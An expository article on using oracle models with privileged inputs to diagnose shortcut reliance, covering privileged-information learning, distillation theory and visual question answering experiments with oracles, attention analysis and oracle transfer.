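# Models with privileged inputs as reference points for detecting shortcut reliance

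## Shortcuts, privileged inputs and what an oracle comparison measures

A model with privileged inputs is a machine learning model that receives information unavailable to the model used in practice, such as perfect labels for the objects in a picture or the worked solution to a mathematics problem. Researchers build such models to produce training targets for ordinary models and to diagnose problems in them. If the privileged model does much better than the ordinary one, the gap may be a sign that the ordinary model never learned the task and instead relies on a pattern in its training data that happens to accompany the right answers. Both uses have a history in image recognition, search ranking and robotics, and have recently spread to language models.

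A rule built on such a regularity is a shortcut if it works on the training distribution but fails when an incidental correlation changes. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, describe a horse detector that relies on green grass. It works in Spain, where its training photographs were taken, and fails in Siberian snow. Suppose somebody traces the animal's outline on every training photograph. The outlines are privileged information, which is input available in training or auditing but not to the deployed model. The deployed model receives only ordinary inputs, in this case the photographs. A classifier that receives the outline whenever it makes a prediction is an oracle. Training the photograph-only model to match the probabilities that the oracle assigns to "horse" and "cow" is called distillation, with the oracle as the privileged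 teacher and the photograph-only model as its student.

If the oracle recognises horses in snow and the deployed model does not, the deployed model may be relying on the grass, but some of that reliance may be correct. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In the paper's synthetic data, a core feature predicted the label 90% of the time. Networks with a hidden layer still leaned towards a feature that was right 85% of the time once the experimenters had amplified it 64-fold relative to the core feature. When the two features are correlated, however, even the best possible classifier uses both. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut feature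 minus an optimal classifier's reliance on it. They could compute that optimum because they had generated the data themselves. Nobody can compute it for photographs of horses, so an oracle is at best a substitute.

### From hidden information to distillation

The idea of training a model with inputs that it will later lack comes from Vladimir Vapnik, who first called it learning using hidden information. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, changed "hidden" to "privileged", and the name is still used. Each training example is a triplet (x, z, y) of an ordinary input x, privileged information z and a label y, and the goal is still to learn a rule that uses only x.

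Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give three examples of privileged information. A pathologist's written report can accompany a biopsy image, a record of complications during surgery can accompany what doctors knew about the patient beforehand, and later exchange rates, taken from historical data, can accompany earlier ones. A pathologist who writes the report from the image alone adds a better reading of the image but no new facts, whereas the complications and later exchange rates are new information. Vapnik and Izmailov call both kinds privileged, but Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, reserve the word for new information. On their definition, z is privileged only if H(y|x) − H(y|x,z) > 0, where H, the entropy, measures the uncertainty that remains about y.

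In Vapnik's best-known demonstration, the task was to tell handwritten 5s from 8s in images of 10 by 10 pixels (Gavrilov, *SVM+*, 2012). The privileged information came from Natalia Pavlovich, a professor of Russian poetry, who wrote a short poem about each of 100 digits and then graded the digits on 21 attributes such as aggressiveness and stability (Nautilus, *Teaching Me Softly*, 2013).

Vapnik's explanation of how poems can help a classifier that will never read one concerns the support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. When no boundary separates the classes cleanly, the method must also estimate a "slack" for every training example, the amount by which that example misses the margin. With ℓ examples, that adds ℓ unknowns. If an ideal teacher supplied the slacks, the bound on the error would shrink in proportion to 1/ℓ instead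 of 1/√ℓ. Vapnik and Izmailov put the difference at 320 training examples against 100,000. Nautilus printed almost the same pair of numbers in its account of the digits, but they come from the theory (320 is roughly the square root of 100,000), not from measuring how much the poems helped.

Real teachers do not know the slacks, so the 2009 method, SVM+, estimates them from z. The privileged information thus marks some training examples as hard and others as easy. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Lapin, Hein and Schiele, 2013) showed that an ordinary support vector machine can always reproduce an SVM+ solution if each training example is given a suitable weight. The poems' contribution to the finished SVM+ classifier therefore amounts to a set of weights on the training examples.

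Distillation began separately, as a way to compress a large model into a small one. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, joined the two lines of work in a procedure of three steps. First, train a teacher to predict y from z. Second, run the teacher over the training examples and record its probabilities as soft labels sᵢ, after dividing its raw scores by a "temperature"; a higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so that the small ones carry more weight. Third, train the student S, which sees only x, to minimise

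L(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1 − λ) · ℓ(yᵢ, S(xᵢ)) + λ · ℓ(sᵢ, S(xᵢ)) ]

Here ℓ(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for predicting q when the target is p, and n is the number of examples. The imitation parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. The student learns only from the true labels when λ = 0 and only from the teacher when λ = 1. Later work often gives the teacher x as well as z.

### The student learns an average

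How much of z can reach the student through this loss? The answer needs one more quantity. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ_y T(y) log [ T(y) / S(y) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For a fixed teacher, it differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant, so minimising one also minimises the other.

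Now hold x fixed. Many values of z may go with the same x, each with probability P(z|x): two patients with identical records before surgery can have very different operations. The teacher gives a separate answer T(y|x,z) for each case. The student cannot tell the cases apart and must give a single distribution S(y|x) for all of them. Its expected KL divergence from the teacher is

Σ_z P(z|x) Σ_y T(y|x,z) log T(y|x,z) − Σ_y T̄(y|x) log S(y|x)

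where T̄(y|x) = Σ_z P(z|x) T(y|x,z) is the teacher's average over everything that z might have been. The student appears only in the second term. That term is the cross-entropy between T̄ and S, and it is smallest when S equals T̄. The best student therefore reproduces the average of the teacher. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove this for language models that learn from a copy of themselves which has read the solution. They also identify the loss that remains at the optimum: it is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's answer and z, given x. No further training of the student can remove it, so a lasting distance between student and teacher is no evidence of a badly trained student.

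Suppose next that the teacher is exact, so that T(y|x,z) = P(y|x,z). The average becomes

T̄(y|x) = Σ_z P(z|x) P(y|x,z) = P(y|x)

and P(y|x) is precisely what a model learns from ordinary labels, given enough of them. In fact, with unlimited data the two training objectives differ only by a constant, whatever the architecture of the student. The privileged information has dropped out.

P(y|x) is the true probability on the training distribution, so it includes the incidental correlations that shortcuts rely on. Suppose a blurred photograph x shows a brown animal on grass. An oracle that also sees the animal's outline z can ignore the grass. A student without the outline has to average over the outlines that the photograph allows, and if horses stand on grass more often than cows do in the training set, horse outlines get more weight in that average. The student's prediction then depends on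 the grass through P(z|x), even though the oracle never used it.

*PAST* (2026) constructs an extreme case of this. A model writes a string of random bits, and a checker accepts the string only if all the bits are the same. For ten bits, the chance of success is 1 in 512. The privileged teacher knows the last bit of the student's string and outputs that bit at every position, so the checker accepts every string the teacher writes itself. The student cannot predict the last bit at any position. Averaged over both possible values of that bit, the teacher's output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already produces each bit with those probabilities, so learning from the teacher does not change it.

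This result holds for the "forward" divergence KL(T ‖ S). If the two distributions are swapped, the optimum is no longer the plain average. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe the forward version as pushing a student to cover all of the teacher's modes and the reverse version as pushing it to settle on one. If the teacher sees z without x, as in the original three steps, its average equals P(y|x) only if x adds nothing about y once z is known. If the teacher is inexact, the student learns the average of the teacher's predictions, including their errors. That average can be worse than P(y|x), but it can be more useful under changed conditions if someone deliberately built the teacher to disregard a correlation.

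### Where a benefit can still come from

With an exact teacher and the forward divergence, the student can benefit only if the data are limited, the optimisation is imperfect, or the student starts from a better initialisation, such as the teacher's own parameters. Four simulations by Lopez-Paz and colleagues show the role of limited data. Each has 50 input variables and only 200 training examples, and the entries below are percentages of correct answers on 10,000 test examples.

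| Privileged information | Oracle | Ordinary model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the class boundary (the labels are noisy) | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| Noise-free copy of the inputs | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| The three variables that determine the label | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Three relevant variables, different ones for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

The student gains in the first and third simulations, where z can be calculated from x, so the ordinary input already contains the information needed. The ordinary model had too few examples to find the rule among 50 variables, and the teacher helps the student find it. In the first simulation, the whole benefit was that the student needed fewer examples. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, reran that simulation with more data, and the ordinary model rose from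 87% at 200 examples to 92% at 500, 94% at 1,000 and 95% at 2,000, while the oracle and the student stayed at 95% throughout.

When z is a noise-free copy of x, it contains information that the noise in x hides. The true signal and its noisy version have a correlation of 1/√2, so their signs agree three times in four, and no model that sees only x can exceed 75% accuracy. The student's gain, from 68% to 70%, was not statistically significant. In the fourth simulation, x does not show which three variables matter for each example, and the student again gains almost nothing from z.

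Unlabelled data can also help when labels are scarce. On a set of small photographs, Lopez-Paz and colleagues gave the teacher clean images and the student noisy ones, with true labels for only 300. Distillation did not help when it used only those 300 images, but it did when the teacher labelled the full training set of 50,000.

Provodin and colleagues conclude that there is no solid evidence of transfer from privileged information. In experiments that earlier researchers had cited as successes, they found that training for longer, or replacing the privileged information with a constant, could close the gap between models trained with and without it. On four real datasets from fields including e-commerce, healthcare and aeronautics, none of the methods they tried beat a model trained without privileged information. Their conclusion is broader than these experiments support, since Yang and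 colleagues did measure gains in ranking. Those gains were larger where positive labels were scarcer, though the averaging result allows for a benefit when labels are scarce.

### A bowl of fruit

The same arithmetic affects oracles used only as reference points, not as teachers. For example, a machine might have to identify a hidden fruit that is an apple 90% of the time and a pear 10% of the time. Its only evidence is a detector that is right 80% of the time, whichever fruit is there.

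Out of 1,000 bowls, 900 hold apples and 100 hold pears. The detector reports "pear" for 80 of the pears and wrongly for 180 of the apples. When it reports "pear", the chance of a pear is therefore 80 in 260, or about 31%, so an ideal reasoner who wants to be right as often as possible answers "apple" every time. Researchers who study such imbalances distinguish head accuracy, on questions whose correct answer is common for their question type, from tail accuracy, on questions whose correct answer is rare. The ideal reasoner scores 100% on the head and 0% on the tail.

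If the detector is instead right 95% of the time, it reports "pear" for 95 pears and 45 apples, so a report of "pear" is correct 68% of the time. The ideal reasoner now follows the detector and scores 95% on both fruits.

| | Apples (head) | Pears (tail) | All bowls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that sees the fruit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ideal reasoner, 80% detector | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Ideal reasoner, 95% detector | 95% | 95% | 95% |
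| Model that always answers "apple" | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The oracle's lead on pears fell from 100 points to 5 only because the detector improved. The reasoning was ideal in both cases. The lead drops abruptly when the detector's accuracy passes 90%. Someone who had only the scores would have diagnosed severe reliance on the base rate in the first case and almost none in the second.

With the 80% detector, the ideal reasoner has exactly the same scores as a model that ignores the detector and says "apple" out of habit. Improving the detector can distinguish them, because the habitual model stays at 0% on pears. Distillation from the oracle would not change the ideal reasoner's answers. Over the 260 reports of "pear", the oracle answers "pear" 80 times and "apple" 180 times, so a student that matches it on average gives "pear" a probability of 31% and still answers "apple". A different goal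 could change the answers. If an error on a pear counted nine times as much as an error on an apple, following the 80% detector would be the better policy, so a score of zero on pears partly reflects what the designers asked for.

### Three causes of an oracle's lead

An oracle can outperform the deployed model because the deployed model lacks information. This explains the entire gap in the fruit bowl example, and it is a major factor wherever the privileged input replaces poor perception, as when an oracle for questions about pictures receives a perfect list of the objects in the scene. The deployed model may also have learned a shortcut and ignore evidence that it does have, like the model that outputs "apple" regardless of the detector's output. Finally, the oracle may have had an easier problem to learn, and so reached a better rule from the same number of examples and training steps.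 This alone explains the oracle's nine-point lead in the simulation with three relevant variables, where x contained everything in z and the data held no incidental correlation to exploit.

Real comparisons mix all three, and the size of the lead does not show how much each contributes. Separate experiments can partly separate them. Better ordinary inputs reduce the share that comes from missing information, while more data and longer training reduce the share that comes from the training path. A content control also helps. It repeats the main run but removes the privileged information, shuffles it, or replaces it with something irrelevant, such as the constant that Provodin and colleagues substituted. If the advantage remains, the content of z did not cause it. The direct test for the shortcut is to change the correlation and see whether accuracy falls, which requires knowing or guessing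 the correlation.

A small lead for the oracle is also weak evidence about whether the other model relies on a shortcut. An oracle that receives outlines but still sees the background may rely on the grass too, and then both models fail in the snow.

### References that receive less

A deployed model can also be compared with a reference model that has less information. A partial-input model sees only a portion of the input that should be insufficient for the task, such as a question without the picture it asks about. Its accuracy shows what score is possible without the missing evidence. In the fruit bowl example, a model with no detector gets 90% of the bowls right, so 90% accuracy from another model doesn't reveal whether it uses the detector. Like the oracle comparison, though, this comparison can't distinguish shortcut reliance from ideal reasoning, because the ideal reasoner with the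 80% detector also gets 90%.

Dagaev and colleagues limited the model's capacity instead of its input. They reasoned that a very simple network can learn only surface regularities, so a data set on which it performs nearly as well as a large network probably contains a shortcut. On handwritten digits whose colour went with their class, a one-layer classifier came within 2.9 percentage points of a 56-layer network, which scored 99.9%. The large network fell to 38.4% on ordinary digits without the colour cue, so the small gap had correctly indicated a shortcut. On photographs with a texture cue, the two networks scored 70.1% and 88.0%, which Dagaev and colleagues also count as close. That is a loose standard for a gap of 18 points, and it shows that the method has no fixed threshold.

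The simple network can also help identify individual images that contain a shortcut. In a second set of experiments, Dagaev and colleagues added a small coloured line to 30% of the training images and tested how well each image's probability of misclassification predicted whether it contained the line. Predictions based on the simple network's probabilities were correct for 91.5% of images. Predictions based on probabilities from a network as large as the one under study were correct for 70.0%, the same as guessing that no image has the line. The large network had also learned to classify the images without the line, so its confidence no longer distinguished the images with it. A weak network works as a reference because its capacity is limited, but for the same reason it will miss any shortcut too complex for it to learn.

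## Visual question answering: an oracle that sees every object

Visual question answering means answering a question in everyday language about a picture, such as "What colour is the banana?" A model that answers "yellow" without examining the banana will usually be right. De Faria, Bastos and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Question Answering*, trace the field's growth to a large public dataset from around 2015, on which the first system answered 57.75% of the questions correctly. By the time of their survey, the best result on that dataset's successor was 84.03%. Both scores count correct answers whether or not the model used the picture to reach them.

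Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021), in *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, built an oracle to study why VQA models fall back on common answers. They suspected that poor perception was the cause. If a model's input often omits or mislabels the object that a question is about, careful reasoning does little to improve its answers during training, and a statistical shortcut is easier to find. A model trained on perfect input should then learn to reason from the same questions. Under this hypothesis, better input changes what a model learns, in addition to reducing its mistakes.

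### The questions and their rare answers

The experiments used GQA, a dataset of about 100,000 real photographs. Human annotators recorded the objects in each photograph and the relations between them as a scene graph, and software used templates to generate questions from these graphs. The balanced training set has about a million questions, each with an answer and a small program of the steps needed to reach it. For example, the program for "Is there a motorbike or a plane?" checks whether each object is present and combines the two results with an "or".

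A second benchmark, GQA-OOD (for "out of distribution"), sorts GQA questions by how rare their correct answer is. It groups the questions by topic, such as furniture, and by the kind of operation they require, then counts how often each answer is correct within each group. The grouping is needed because "yellow" is a common answer for bananas but a rare one for most other things. In the version that Kervadec's group used in a companion paper, the head is the 20% most frequent answers in a group, and the tail is the 20% least frequent.

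GQA-OOD leaves the training data unchanged. An older benchmark, VQA-CP, instead gives the training and test questions opposite answer distributions, so random predictions can raise a model's score.

### Annotations in place of a detector

The ordinary model in the comparison had two stages, as was usual at the time. First, an object detector proposed a set of boxes, typically 36 per picture, and described each with 2,048 numbers for appearance and four for position. Then a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, combined these objects with the words of the question and chose an answer from a fixed list. Kervadec and colleagues used a transformer called tiny-LXMERT, which has 26 million trainable parameters, compared with 212 million in the full-sized LXMERT.

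Most of this design's problems start in the first stage, object detection. A follow-up paper, *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes two kinds of error. The detector may miss an object or report it twice, and it may describe two objects of the same class quite differently because they look different.

The oracle had the same small transformer but no detector. It received every box that human annotators had drawn on the picture, each with a code for the object's class, so it still had to find the objects that mattered for the question.

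Kervadec and colleagues plotted the accuracy of both models against the rarity of the correct answer. The ordinary model's accuracy drops sharply towards the rarest answers, while the oracle's stays high. The plot has no printed values, but the companion paper, *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021), reports accuracy of about 80% for the oracle and about 20% for the ordinary model on difficult questions with rare answers. The oracle's overall accuracy was 91.5%.

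The 20% presumably describes only the far end of the curve. On the complete GQA-OOD test, tiny-LXMERT scored 47.5% on the tail, less than eight points below its 55.2% on the head. A model that knew only the most common answer in each group would have scored zero on the tail, so tiny-LXMERT was clearly using other evidence for many of its answers. Its reliance on shortcuts is a matter of degree, and the contrast between 80% and 20% makes that reliance look greater than the benchmark's tail score does.

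The oracle also did worse on rare answers, with accuracy roughly 11 points below its overall figure. Missing objects cannot explain the drop, since the oracle sees every object. It too may have learned to favour common answers, or it may have had too few training examples of the rare ones.

### Attention inside the two models

Accuracy alone could not show how either model arrived at its answers, so Kervadec and colleagues also examined their attention. A transformer represents each word and each object as a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads. In a head, item i, which might be the word "knife", receives a weighted average of information from other items j:

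x′ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · uⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · uₘ / √d)

The vectors q, u and v are learned transformations of the items' current vectors, and d is their length. For each item i, the weights αᵢⱼ sum to one. They can concentrate on a single item or spread evenly over all of them.

To measure this concentration, Kervadec and colleagues counted how many items, k, it takes to reach 90% of the total attention weight, starting with the largest. Suppose a head distributes the attention for the word "knife" over 36 objects. If one object has a weight of 0.95, k is 1. If all 36 have equal weights, k is 33. A low k means the attention is focused, and a k close to the number of items means the head does little more than average over them.

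Some of the oracle's heads had focused attention on nearly every question, and others had nearly uniform attention on every question. A third group, which Kervadec and colleagues call "bimorph", switched between the two and occurred mostly in the oracle. Their behaviour depended on what the question required, which GQA's annotations sort into 54 functions. Attention was focused for many questions that asked the model to choose between options. It was nearly uniform for questions about the weather or the location, perhaps because the whole scene is relevant to them. In one layer, heads that switched across the full set of questions each stayed in one mode on questions about choosing a colour.

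To compare the two models, Kervadec and colleagues collected the k values of the 80 heads in the layers that combine words and objects for each question, and projected these lists of 80 numbers onto a plane. The oracle's points clustered by the function of the question more clearly than the ordinary model's. The oracle had apparently learned to use different heads for different kinds of question.

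To test whether the focus mattered, Kervadec and colleagues pruned one type of head at a time, forcing all heads of that type to spread their attention evenly, and measured the oracle's accuracy again. Pruning the heads through which objects attend to other objects barely changed accuracy, which went from 91.5% to 91.4%. Pruning the heads through which objects take in information from the words lowered it to 68.1%, and pruning the two types that update the words lowered it to 52.8% and 37.9%. The paper describes the effect of pruning the object-updating heads as slight, but that description fits only the first type, since pruning the second lowered accuracy by 23 points.

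Kervadec and colleagues infer that the oracle does most of its reasoning by transforming the words based on the picture. The architecture already makes that result likely. The model reads its answer from a marker placed among the words of the question, so anything the picture contributes has to reach the words first. Pruning establishes more firmly than the plots of k that the oracle needs focused attention in those heads. But this finding only concerns how the oracle computes its answers, and a model could use the same heads to compute a shortcut.

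### A knife and a mirror

The companion paper describes VisQA, a tool for inspecting such computations one picture at a time. It displays all 136 attention heads, links their weights to the corresponding words and boxes, and recalculates the answer when the user flattens a head's weights or types a new question.

One of its demonstrations concerns the question "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" The knife was at the bottom, but tiny-LXMERT answered "yes" with more than 95% confidence. A bias toward the most common answer wouldn't explain this error, because "no" is correct for 67% of questions of this sort. Jaunet and colleagues found that the detector had missed the knife. None of the model's heads connected the word "knife" with a suitable object, and one spread its attention over various objects, mostly fruit. In the oracle, a head connected the word to the annotated knife.

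Missing information explains why the model could not know the answer, but not why it confidently answered "yes". If the detector misses knives equally often wherever they lie, the best answer to a list without a knife is "no". A model that merely followed the base rate would also answer "no". The "yes" fits neither ideal reasoning nor the suspected shortcut, but a comparison of accuracy scores would have counted it as one more error to be explained by either missing information or the shortcut.

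The mirror example is closer to a direct test for a shortcut. A model correctly answered "mirror" to the question "Is this a mirror or a sofa?", whose answer in GQA is "mirror" 85% of the time. When a user asked whether the same picture contained a mirror, the model answered "no". It failed once it could no longer rely on the base rate, so its first answer probably had not depended on recognising the mirror. This test covers only one picture, but it needed no oracle.

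### From rare answers to reasoning

Kervadec and colleagues conjecture from the flat accuracy curve that the oracle is closer to real reasoning. They concede that there is "no formal proof", since nobody has a record of correct reasoning to compare the model with, but they consider the evidence sufficient. They also caution that GQA's template questions are a restricted setting.

They define reasoning as "algebraically manipulating words and visual objects to answer a new question", treat it as the opposite of exploiting spurious biases, and measure it by accuracy on rare answers. A complete list of objects will improve that accuracy, and so count as better reasoning, whether or not the model has learned a better procedure. The rule in *VisQA* for identifying bias has the same problem. It counts a model as exploiting bias when the model gives a common answer to a question whose correct answer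 is rare. The ideal reasoner with the weak fruit detector did this with every pear, so the rule would count it as exploiting bias.

Poor input could explain a loss confined to the tail even if a detector had identical error rates for rare and common answers, as the fruit detector did. In their supplement, Kervadec and colleagues report that their detector finds similar proportions of the objects involved in head and tail questions. That check covers only whether a box is in the right place, and a well-placed box with the wrong description is no use to the transformer.

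The oracle also has an advantage unrelated to reasoning, because GQA's questions and answers come from the same annotations that the oracle receives. If an annotator called a sofa a bench, the mistake appears in both the answer key and the oracle's input, and a model that correctly recognised the sofa would be marked wrong. The oracle would therefore keep some of its lead even over a model with perfect perception.

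The attention analysis has these problems too. The number k measures how many items share the weight but not which ones, so a head that links "knife" to the knife and a head that links it to an orange can both have a k of 1. The oracle's cleaner input may also sharpen attention by itself. Every annotated knife has the same class code, so a head can learn to match the word to one fixed pattern. The ordinary model has to match it to descriptions that vary from knife to knife and sometimes resemble fruit. Easier matching would likely make heads more focused and make them vary more with the question, as would better reasoning.

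GQA would support a stronger test, because the program attached to each question identifies the objects needed to answer it. The follow-up paper already matches annotated objects with detected boxes by their overlap, so one could keep only the questions for which the detector found and correctly described every necessary object. If the ordinary model still did much worse on the rare answers among these questions, missing objects could not explain the gap, and a learned preference for common answers would be the likelier cause.

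### The oracle on detected classes

The oracle's lead over the ordinary model depended on the accuracy of its input. When Kervadec and colleagues fed the oracle classes assigned by the detector, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 58.8%, below the ordinary model's 61.7%. The input was still a list of boxes and class codes, so the main change was that the list could now be wrong or incomplete.

This is also the right comparison for testing the original hypothesis. If training on perfect input teaches a model to reason, a model trained that way should do better than the ordinary one when both use a detector's output, but it scored about three points lower.

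The oracle may still have learned a sound procedure that breaks down on unreliable input. A class code discards the 2,048 numbers describing appearance that the ordinary model receives, including hints that a doubtful "orange" might be something else. Training on complete lists also prepared the oracle poorly for missing and duplicated objects. But the soundness of its procedure is an assumption, because its measured lead disappears without the perfect list. A fairer test of what it learned is to start from its parameters and continue training on detected objects, as the next section discusses.

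Improving the detector is another way to estimate how much of the oracle's lead is due to its input. The follow-up by Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues did this with a model initialized with the oracle's parameters. Raising the number of boxes from 36 to 100 left its accuracy on a GQA test set at 57.0%. Better visual features, from a system designed for vision-and-language tasks, raised it to 59.6%. This gain of 2.6 points is small compared with the oracle's 30-point lead, but the upgrade was also a small change compared with replacing the detector with human annotators.

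### Correct descriptions for current models

Tiny-LXMERT and its detector are now outdated. Current vision-language models write free text and accept a written description in place of an image, so an experimenter can give correct information to the model under study without training a second one. This removes easier training as one of the three possible causes of an oracle's lead. The experiment then tests more directly whether the model answers correctly once it has the facts.

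Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, tested 16 open-weight models on that question. Each problem shows one example of an invented concept and up to five counterexamples. The pictures are of animals with a controlled shape, skin texture and pattern, and exactly one of these attributes defines the concept. If the example is a striped, woolly cat and a counterexample is a striped, woolly horse, the concept must be the cat shape. The model then has to classify new pictures.

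In the four conditions, the models received the images, their own readings of the attributes as text, the correct attributes as text, or the rule itself. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Images | Own readings | Correct attributes | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
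| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.617 | 0.681 | 0.959 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.671 | 0.719 | 0.849 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.659 | 0.714 | 0.777 | 1.000 |

InternVL3.5 had the lowest score of the three models with images but the highest with correct attributes, which left almost no shortfall for poor reasoning to explain. Qwen3-VL gained only six points when correct attributes replaced its own readings. It still scored 22 points lower than it did with the rule, and missing information can't explain that gap because the attributes gave it everything it needed. A shortcut might explain it, but a model may also fail to work out the rule without relying on any particular habit.

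The column of own readings serves as a control. Replacing the images with the model's own descriptions raised all three scores by about five or six points, a gain that would have been mistaken for an effect of perception if images had been compared directly with correct text. Ogata and colleagues caution that changing the input format is itself an intervention. Because of the cost, they did not run the two strongest models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon, with correct attributes. These models scored 0.886 and 0.904 from images alone.

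Results are less consistent for diagrams in physics and geometry. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of the 2025 generation with the question alone, with the diagram, with the model's own caption and with a human-written caption. On Geometry3K (school geometry problems), average accuracy was 13.1% without the diagram, 46.9% with it and 73.2% with the human caption. On PhysReason (physics problems), the diagram made almost no difference on average (28.6% without it and 28.7% with it), while the human caption raised accuracy to 39.0%.

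The physics average combines very different results from different models. Across three physics benchmarks, human captions raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 44.0% to 62.1% but slightly lowered Llama 4 Maverick's, from 39.2% to 38.5%. With the human caption, Gemini solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed with the diagram, while Llama solved 7% of those it had failed. Averaging across models would wrongly suggest that both had a moderate perception problem.

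However, human captions are not a true upper limit. On geometry, Gemini did better with its own captions (71.4%) than with human ones (67.0%). Jaiswal and colleagues also count recognising the physical principle in a diagram as part of perception, so a caption that names the principle may include some of what other researchers would call reasoning.

Where no correct descriptions exist, a stronger model can supply them. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions written by two frontier models that had not seen the question, and counted how many earlier failures this corrected. They also did the reverse, having a frontier model reason from the weaker model's description. On MathVista, a benchmark meant to test mathematical reasoning with pictures, better descriptions corrected more failures than better reasoning did for all four models. On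 another benchmark, MME, which of the two helped more depended on the model. The same failure can be corrected either way, so the method does not divide a model's errors into two separate groups.

Even a description written before the question is known may contain some reasoning, because describing a puzzle well can require working out which features matter. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, similarly notes that a model that describes a puzzle and then solves it in the same response may have done part of the computation before writing the description. The paper therefore treats its labels of perception and reasoning errors as "diagnostic signals rather than as a causal decomposition".

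## Visual question answering: passing the oracle's patterns to a deployable model

Deployed models don't have human annotations of the objects in a photograph, so the visual oracle is of practical use only if something it has learned can be passed to a model that works from a detector's output. *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* proposes a method called oracle transfer, in which the student starts its own training from the oracle's parameters. The oracle acts as a privileged teacher, but the method does not use distillation.

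### Four steps and two equal gains

The first step is to train the oracle on annotated boxes and class codes, for up to 40 passes through the training questions. The second is to copy its parameters into the deployable model, except for the first visual layers, which start again from random values because the two models receive objects in different formats. An optional third step is large-scale pretraining on extra questions, with auxiliary tasks such as filling in missing words. The last step is to train the whole model on GQA questions with detected objects, which took ten passes in the follow-up by Kervadec and colleagues.

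On GQA-OOD, without pretraining, transfer raised tail accuracy from 42.9% to 48.5% and head accuracy from 49.5% to 55.5%. The original paper presents the higher tail accuracy as evidence that the student depends less on biases in the data. But the head gained slightly more than the tail (6.0 points against 5.6), so the gap did not shrink. A model that had mainly stopped defaulting to common answers should gain more on the tail than on the head. In the fruit bowl example, a model that switched from always answering "apple" to following the 95% detector would gain 95 points on pears and lose five on apples. Similar gains on head and tail fit a model that improved at the task in general, whether through better reasoning, better use of the visual input or simply more training.

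A correct rare answer is also hardly better evidence than a correct common one that a model used the right part of the picture. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) checked whether each answer depended on the objects relevant to the question. LXMERT answered 47.1% of the tail (rare-answer) questions in GQA-OOD correctly, but about two-thirds of those correct answers (31.0 of the 47.1 percentage points) did not depend on the relevant objects. The share was almost the same for head (common-answer) questions.

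### Pretraining and the visual layers

Pretraining reduced the benefit of transfer in the first paper, and in the follow-up the benefit disappeared. The pretrained model scored 47.5% on the tail without transfer and 47.1% with it. On the head, the scores were 55.2% and 54.8%. Pretraining used about 15 times as many questions as the balanced training set, but no more photographs.

One explanation is that the extra questions teach the same things as the oracle stage. That would fit the general rule that a privileged teacher helps most when data are limited. However, pretraining comes after the oracle stage, and its 20 passes through a much larger set of questions may have overwritten what the oracle's parameters contained. Running the oracle stage after pretraining would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, transfer may still reach much the same accuracy with less computation where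 annotations already exist. Kervadec and colleagues estimate that training the oracle took 30 hours on one graphics processor and that pretraining took 100 hours on two.

Another experiment tested how much of the oracle could be reused unchanged. If the oracle had learned a sound procedure that lacked only a suitable visual input, retraining just the visual layers should be enough. Doing so gave an overall accuracy of 61.7%, the same as the ordinary model's, while retraining all the parameters gave 66.3%. So the oracle's parameters were a good starting point for training, but the deployable model could not simply adopt the oracle's procedure with new visual layers.

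The student kept some of the oracle's attention patterns in a weaker form. Some resemblance is expected because the student began as a copy of the oracle, and it would appear even if the patterns did not contribute to the gain in accuracy. The follow-up acknowledges that the transfer loses much of what the oracle had learned.

### Perfect input without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on detected objects could itself bring back a preference for common answers. A second study, Reich and Schultz's *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), shows what a model learns from perfect input without later fine-tuning. It described annotated and detected objects in the same format, as word vectors for the object's name and attributes plus its position, so a model trained on annotations could take the detector's output directly, with no new visual layers.

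They split GQA so that one test set had the same answer distribution as the training set and another had a different one. They also picked out the questions for which the detector had found and correctly described every necessary object, about a quarter of each test set, so missing or wrong descriptions cannot explain mistakes on these questions. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three versions of a small LXMERT on these questions, all using detected objects at test time.

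| Objects in training | Familiar answers | Changed answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 80.3 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
| Detected, with errors in the relevant objects corrected | 82.8 | 69.9 | 12.9 |
| Annotated | 75.5 | 69.4 | 6.1 |

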